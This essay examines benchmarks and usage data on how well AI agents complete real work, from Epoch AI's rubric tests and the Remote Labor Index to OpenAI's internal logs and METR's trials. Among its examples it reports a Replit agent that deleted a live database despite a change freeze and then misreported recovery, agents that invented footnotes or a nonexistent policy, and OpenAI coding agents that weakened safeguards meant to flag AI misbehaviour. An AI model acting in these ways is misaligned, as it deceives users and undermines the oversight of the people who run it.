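None of the agents passed. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, and the page worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of an article into the publishing site Substack and then made up the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, Ho still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. For each task, he estimated a 5% to 10% chance that an agent would succeed by the end of the year.

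Epoch AI then expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of tasks its staff do regularly. Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect of an employee's work, and only a score of 100% means the task would be fine to automate. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for six models on five categories of task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it.

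The next models didn't meet the standard either. Hong (2026) tested six in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and all fell short, including the two in the title, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises "professional outputs that match industry standards", but Epoch AI did not find this in tests on its own work.

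### How 65% of a rubric can be none of the tasks

Suppose five tasks have 20 rubric items each. An agent that meets 13 items on every task scores 65% but completes none of them. An agent that meets all 20 items on three tasks, and five of the 40 items on the other two, also scores 65% but completes three. Epoch AI's results follow the first pattern, in which partial credit is spread across unfinished tasks.

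The items also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run, so the missing 35% may account for most of the difficulty.

A single missed item can undermine a whole task, as it did when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on the tokens each model could use too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have suspected the limit, raised it and rerun the experiment. Astra treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced results would have passed Astra's work, but the conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it.

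Fable 5.1 failed in a less dangerous way when it designed a graphic. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still crammed in too much information to communicate anything well. Epoch AI's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same request. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is good evidence that the gains carry into practice. But a set that drops each task once models can do it will always show them failing, so the 65% describes only the work that Epoch AI still needs people for.

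The number of tasks that agents can fully complete could rise quickly, for the same reason that scores on long tasks can stay low and then jump. If a task has 20 rubric items and an agent meets each one independently, raising its success rate per item from 90% to 99% raises the share of such tasks it completes from 12% to 82%. Employers therefore can't hand over much work until rubric scores are close to the maximum.

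### What a paying client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses finished jobs from the freelance market. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. They added some projects from other sources and filtered the collection down to 240, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

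Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned detailed rubrics because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 passed 1.7%. Some failures were crude, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, or a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Evaluators judged that 45.6% of the deliverables were poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. Some had more than one of these problems. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data retrieval.

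By July 2026, Fable 5 had the top score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. (Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5, the figure first published.) With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 4.6 points, so sampling error does not explain the rise.

Part of the gain came from changes in how the agents were run. The 2025 agents had at most $30 to spend on each project. The new ones had $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They also had a critic, a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results but doesn't say by how much.

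The newer failures are harder to spot. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version looked good until an evaluator examined the prongs holding the stone, which were low-effort. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

This helps explain why the Center for AI Safety still pays people to grade. It built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. The judge is an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's.

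| Models | Pass rate, human graders | Pass rate, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models correctly but made the newest ones look two to three times as capable as they were. It would have had to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry to catch the fake picture, and agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. A company that uses a model to check an agent's work could be fooled in the same way.

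The index also tests METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder for agents. On these projects, the pass rate is flat or rises slightly with the time the professional took. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly but current models can't do it, while a model can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A design studio therefore can't use a time horizon measured on code to judge how long a job it can delegate.

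### Expert parity and 2.5% for the same model

GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, according to Epoch AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the same model, at medium effort, passed 2.5% of the benchmark's projects.

*GDPval* has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals in each occupation write its tasks from their own experience. Graders from the same occupation then judge whether the model's output is better than, as good as or worse than the professional's, without knowing which is which. Snorkel AI reports that Claude Opus 4.1 led in 2025, with output as good as or better than the professional's on just under half of the 220 public tasks. A model at parity may still do some tasks poorly, and a second expert would also lose many of the comparisons with the first.

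The kind of work tested probably explains most of the gap. Different pass marks alone can't explain a gap this large, because both tests compare the agent with a professional and give credit for a tie. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The projects in their own test more often end in a video, a 3D model or a set of drawings, and the agent has to produce all the files and make them consistent with one another. Within that test, too, agents did best when the work was mostly text or images.

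Ho criticizes GDPval's tasks as cleaner than real work, a criticism METR accepts about its own suite. Outsiders also have trouble checking GDPval's results. In *GDPVAL*, amaarora (2025) points out that OpenAI released only 220 of the tasks and not the full scaffold, which amaarora had to rebuild to run the test.

GDPx is designed to be harder than either. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released it on 1 November 2026 with 206 tasks from 14 specialist data companies. The tasks cover 11 fields where the firm expects the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, law, quantitative trading and materials science. The firm deliberately left out industries such as real estate. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 12%. By 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2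 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Test | Work | Standard | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's regular tasks | Every rubric item | 65% of items, no task passed (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | As good as the professional's, and a client would accept it | 15.8% of projects (July 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | Blind comparison with an expert's work | Parity with experts (by February 2026) |
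| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 specialist fields | All or nothing in law and finance | 19.3% (November 2026) |

These percentages don't estimate how much of the economy AI can automate. Low scores on GDPx partly reflect the choice to make it hard, because it would serve its purpose poorly if models could already do most of it. Refusals also lower scores, because safety filters sometimes block the leading models on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore also publish a ranking that leaves out those fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either ranking could be called correct. The ranking that counts refusals is more useful to a biology company that wants to buy an agent.

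### Code that passes its tests

Software has the same problem, though less severely. A unit test checks what a program does, but maintainers also have to read the code, fit it in with the rest of the project and keep it working for years. This probably explains why agents in METR's work did worse when people, rather than tests, judged their code.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, tries to apply some of that standard by requiring code fit for a production codebase. On its hardest set, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Opus 4.8 13.4% and GPT-5.5 5.7%, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. Fable 5 had solved nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, but FrontierCode has harder tasks as well as stricter grading, so the grading can't explain the whole drop. Version 2.0 also relies partly on a model as judge, and experience with the Remote Labor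 Index suggests that such a judge may be too generous to new models.

### Whether the tests are too harsh

Epoch AI tested only five categories of work, and agents passed none. If these were a random sample of the group's work, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with agents being able to do up to 45% of it. The categories aren't random, and they come from one research organisation with its own taste in charts and prose. The details of the failures are more informative than the count. GDPx has enough tasks to distinguish Astra from Gemini 4 Carbon, but Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is about six tasks, well within the margin of error.

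Graders may judge work more severely when they know a machine produced it. Graders on the Remote Labor Index know this because they compare the agent's files with a reference they can identify as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable grading because almost everything failed in 2025. Evaluators who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. Bias can't explain why an eight-second video or an empty file failed, but it could matter more now that agents produce work close to the passing standard. A blind comparison of a few dozen projects would show how much it matters.

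Professionals also rarely have to get everything right on the first attempt. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game. Each time, Mollick explained what was wrong and the model fixed it within minutes, though it hadn't identified any of the problems itself. He thought the result would have taken a person months. The first version might well have failed a test that allowed only one attempt.

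Nine months earlier, by contrast, Ho's 40 comments weren't enough to fix an article by Opus 4.5. Newer models may respond better to criticism, but two people's experiences with different tasks can't establish that. Fable 5 failed 84% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index even with some feedback from a critic, which won't object to a joyless website if it shares the model's taste.

The last objection is that all-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for useful work that falls short of passing. The Remote Labor Index partly addresses this with a second measure, in which evaluators compare two agents' attempts and judge which is closer to acceptable. By this measure, agents improved steadily in 2025 while pass rates were still near zero.

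Even a low pass rate can save money if failed attempts cost little. If a company gave every project to Fable 5 first and hired a freelancer only when the result was unacceptable, a 15.8% pass rate would save it an average of $100 on a $633 project, but only $32 on one at the median price of $200, before paying for the agent. The agent may spend up to $150 on each attempt, so the company could easily lose money on the typical project. These figures probably overstate the savings, since Manus's successes in 2025 made up 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value.

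A failed attempt is more useful as a draft when its faults are easy to find. A client can see at once that a graphic is cluttered and ask for a simpler one. But a researcher looking for the fault in Astra's pilot experiment has to examine the runs that returned nothing and work out why, which takes much of the skill the agent was supposed to replace.

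## Evidence from agents in use

When a researcher hands a job to an agent at work, the logs record the request, any corrections along the way and often the result. These jobs come from real work and weren't selected because a program could grade them. But the researcher chooses which jobs to hand over, so when results improve, logs alone can't show whether the agent got better or the researcher chose more suitable jobs. A randomised trial can distinguish the two, though such trials have become hard to run.

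### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how its research staff use coding agents. OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November, and its main result appears in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In October, agents finished without human help an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

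OpenAI sorts tasks by its estimate of how long a human would take, whereas METR pays people to do its tasks and times them. The outcomes in the September report are also estimates, because an AI agent examined each session and classified the result. OpenAI left out the sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a lot. If 30 out of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 35 have no clear outcome, the reported rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. An AI classifier may also be too generous to newer models, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was.

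The rate of success without intervention excludes work that an agent and a researcher finish together. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those interventions may have rescued a failing run, and others may only have added a detail the researcher forgot to mention.

### What the researchers chose to delegate

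OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure a change in ability alone. The effect could be large, because success rates vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but on 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run and serve models.

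Suppose a team gives its agents only the second kind of job in March, and by October 39% of the jobs are monitoring while the rest are unchanged. The team's success rate would rise from 25% to 46% even though the agents had not improved. OpenAI's actual mix of jobs moved in this direction. In January, its agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, and by August monitoring and technical help had grown notably.

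The choice of tasks can also hide progress. A researcher who trusts an agent more may give it harder problems of the same length, which lowers the rate. Scores on many benchmarks rose over the same months, so the agents probably improved. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by calculating both months' rates with the same mix of tasks, just as statisticians adjust for age when they compare two countries' death rates.

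### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

OpenAI's agents fail more than half of these two-to-four-hour tasks, while on METR's chart the best models finish a working week's work about half the time. Naam compares the two at 80% success, which is closer to what an employer needs. He estimates that the leading model had a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale on 1 September. That is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his estimate for Google's, which he bases on Gemini 4 Argon's documents. The ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

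His lower ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, are based on the models behind each company's data instead of the leading model. They imply a benchmark horizon of a little over six hours.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

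Naam calculates his benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses METR's horizons as one of its inputs, so the two sets of horizons aren't independent. The conversion is also least certain for the strongest models, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on its older tasks unreliable.

Based on METR's published figures, 26.7 hours appears too high. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double every 1.5 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the fastest pace reported for the new suite, it would have reached about four hours, which is 20 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore plausible, while the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably several times too large.

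We can also check the internal side of the comparison by drawing METR's S-shaped curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month. The table assumes that every task in the first group lasted 2.8 hours and every task in the second lasted 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
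| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. It is sensitive to small changes in the success rate because it is extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, which is still a small fraction of four hours.

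The curve is also relevant to Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing far more slowly than forecast. The horizon at 80% success barely changed between March and October, while the horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's own estimates. By this rough calculation, agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but hardly better at reliably finishing short ones.

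### Objections to the comparison

Naam addresses three objections in an addendum, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. That objection is fair, but using METR's own trend instead still leaves about a 20-fold gap.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a November study of its research. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that couldn't explain the gap, because the matched ratios compare OpenAI's and Google's models only with the horizons expected of those same models.

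The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask for an experiment that can't work or a bug fix that depends on a missing file, and no agent can succeed at those. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October curve would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the rest. If a fifth were, it would give 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, but four hours is still more than five times as long as 44 minutes.

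The two scales may also measure human time differently. METR times people who have never seen the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a job that METR would count as four hours OpenAI might count as one. Nobody has published the same tasks timed both ways, so the size of this effect is unknown. Researchers also give an agent looser instructions than it gets in a benchmark, because they can answer its questions or correct its work later.

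Given these differences, "wrong" is too strong a word for METR's chart, which reports performance on METR's tasks. But Naam's criticism applies to anyone who reads the horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to an agent.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

Logs can't show how long the work would have taken without an agent. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR designed to measure this. Sixteen developers listed 246 issues in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each issue would take, and the researchers then randomly assigned it, with equal probability, to be done with or without AI allowed. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7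 Sonnet.

The outcome was the change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The issues were defined before the coin flip, so AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into three. Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten.

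The trial is strong evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned that it didn't show AI to be useless in other settings or predict what later models would do. Its most lasting result may be the 39-point gap between the developers' estimates of the time they saved and the measured effect. Companies that ask their staff how much time agents save them should expect similar errors. In OpenAI's November survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents. That shows how much researchers value the agents, but it is poor evidence of how much faster the researchers work with them.

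### Why the newer estimate is unreliable

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The table gives the change in completion time when AI was allowed.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
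| 47 new | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, but METR is more worried that the developers who gain the most from AI were avoiding the trial. Some refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI.

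A small share of such tasks can raise the total saving substantially. Suppose AI cuts the time on submitted tasks by 4%, and a tenth of all work consists of unsubmitted tasks that AI would shorten by 90%. The total saving is then 13%, about three times what the trial would measure. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a similar pattern among submitted tasks. The speedup was 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

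METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the developers who dislike working without AI. Some participants didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Recording time became harder too, because a developer who starts an agent and works on something else for an hour could reasonably log an hour for the first task or only the two minutes spent writing the request.

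METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the recent models more strongly, as causing "material acceleration". The more cautious wording fits the intervals better. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop people from holding back tasks, but would make recruiting even harder.

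### More code and more progress

Trials have run into difficulties, so some researchers have turned to measuring output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used standard economic models to estimate what this implies for a researcher's total output. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, then coding agents alone have more than doubled that output under all the models he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

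The assumption about quality is the weak point, since agents can write longer code for the same function. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, argues that delegating more tasks doesn't automatically speed up progress. He points out that many software teams now have AI write almost all their code and release changes moderately faster, but it is unclear whether the software has improved for its users. He thinks people will keep doing the work between the tasks, which is essential and hard to specify.

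### Step limits and human review

Companies outside the AI laboratories have mostly given agents short, supervised jobs. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed hundreds of practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or a pilot. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. People check the results in 74% of the systems.

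Errors accumulate over a long task, and a step limit reduces how much work is lost to them. If someone checks the work every five steps, a mistake wastes at most five steps of work.

The interviewed teams describe other precautions. Sixteen of the 20 use a fixed workflow, so the agent decides how to do each step but not which steps to take. One agent that helps engineers with system failures can write a report but can't change the system. Other agents work in an isolated copy of the system, where a program checks their work before it goes live. More than half of the deployed agents serve the company's employees, who can spot an error before it reaches a customer.

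Teams seldom rely on benchmarks. Three quarters of the teams interviewed had no set of test tasks with known answers, and compared versions by trying them with users or asking experts. One team had to keep running an old model alongside its replacement because the new one broke parts of its agent. The team's prompts and software depended on how the old model behaved, so a higher benchmark score for the new model would not have helped.

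Participants answered the question about steps for only 60 systems, so the margin of error on the 68% is about 12 points. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and teams with failed projects had little reason to take part. The data date from April to November 2025, before the release of any of today's leading models. Step limits may well have loosened since then, but Pan and colleagues expect some teams to keep human review as a permanent part of the design.

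### How long agents run

Developers' own usage data suggest that people now give agents much bigger jobs. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 80.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for requests of more than an hour and 25.6% for requests of more than eight hours.

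These figures are based on a model's estimate of the size of each request, not on how long the agent ran or whether it succeeded. They also count people rather than requests, so a user who asked for 200 small fixes and one eight-hour project is included in the 25.6%.

OpenAI's runtime figures are also easy to misread, because they add up the hours of agents running at the same time. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. More than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, so much of the total comes from running agents in parallel. Six agents that each need a correction every 20 minutes would produce a similar total to six that work alone all day.

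The most useful number for a buyer is how long a typical agent works before a person has to correct it. None of these figures measures that, though the 46% success rate without intervention comes closest.

### Failures in products

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. This was a failure of tool use, because the agent ran a valid command that his instructions forbade. Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one, so that the same mistake would do less harm.

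A few months earlier, users of Cursor were logged out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI system answering under the name Sam replied that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule, and some customers cancelled before the company could correct the answer. This was a retrieval failure, because the system supplied a plausible but nonexistent rule when it should have found the actual policy or reported that it had found none.

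Both products used models that are now old, but agents still take forbidden actions. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to an incident report the company published in October 2026.

A single mistake can also still make a long chain of work fail. OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model that month and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The error was easy to trace because OpenAI had published the reasoning. It would have been harder to find for a company that received only an agent's final answer.

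Individual cases can't show how common such failures are, because companies have little reason to publicise the small ones and nobody counts the thousands of sessions that went well. Each case is still useful to designers because it shows them an action that the software should have blocked or a claim that it should have checked.

### A help desk with fewer visitors

Technical support inside OpenAI is the clearest case of measured gains carrying over into use. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to coding agents, and one team ended its sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts in one of the main channels for technical questions have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead.

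The drop in questions reflects a change in what people did, which makes it better evidence than a success rate estimated by a classifier. OpenAI didn't run a trial, so better infrastructure could also explain the drop. But the work suits agents because they have the error message and the code, they can try one repair after another, and the researcher soon sees whether the experiment runs.

Pan and colleagues describe gains in work that is harder to check. Some of the teams they interviewed report that agents finish jobs ten times as fast as people, even when each response takes minutes. One agent prepares the paperwork clinicians need to get an insurer's approval for treatment. It follows a fixed sequence, from looking up the patient's coverage to reviewing whether the treatment is necessary, and sends its lowest-confidence cases to an expert. The team may learn of an error only when an approval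 is delayed or money is lost, so experts also check a random sample of the high-confidence cases.
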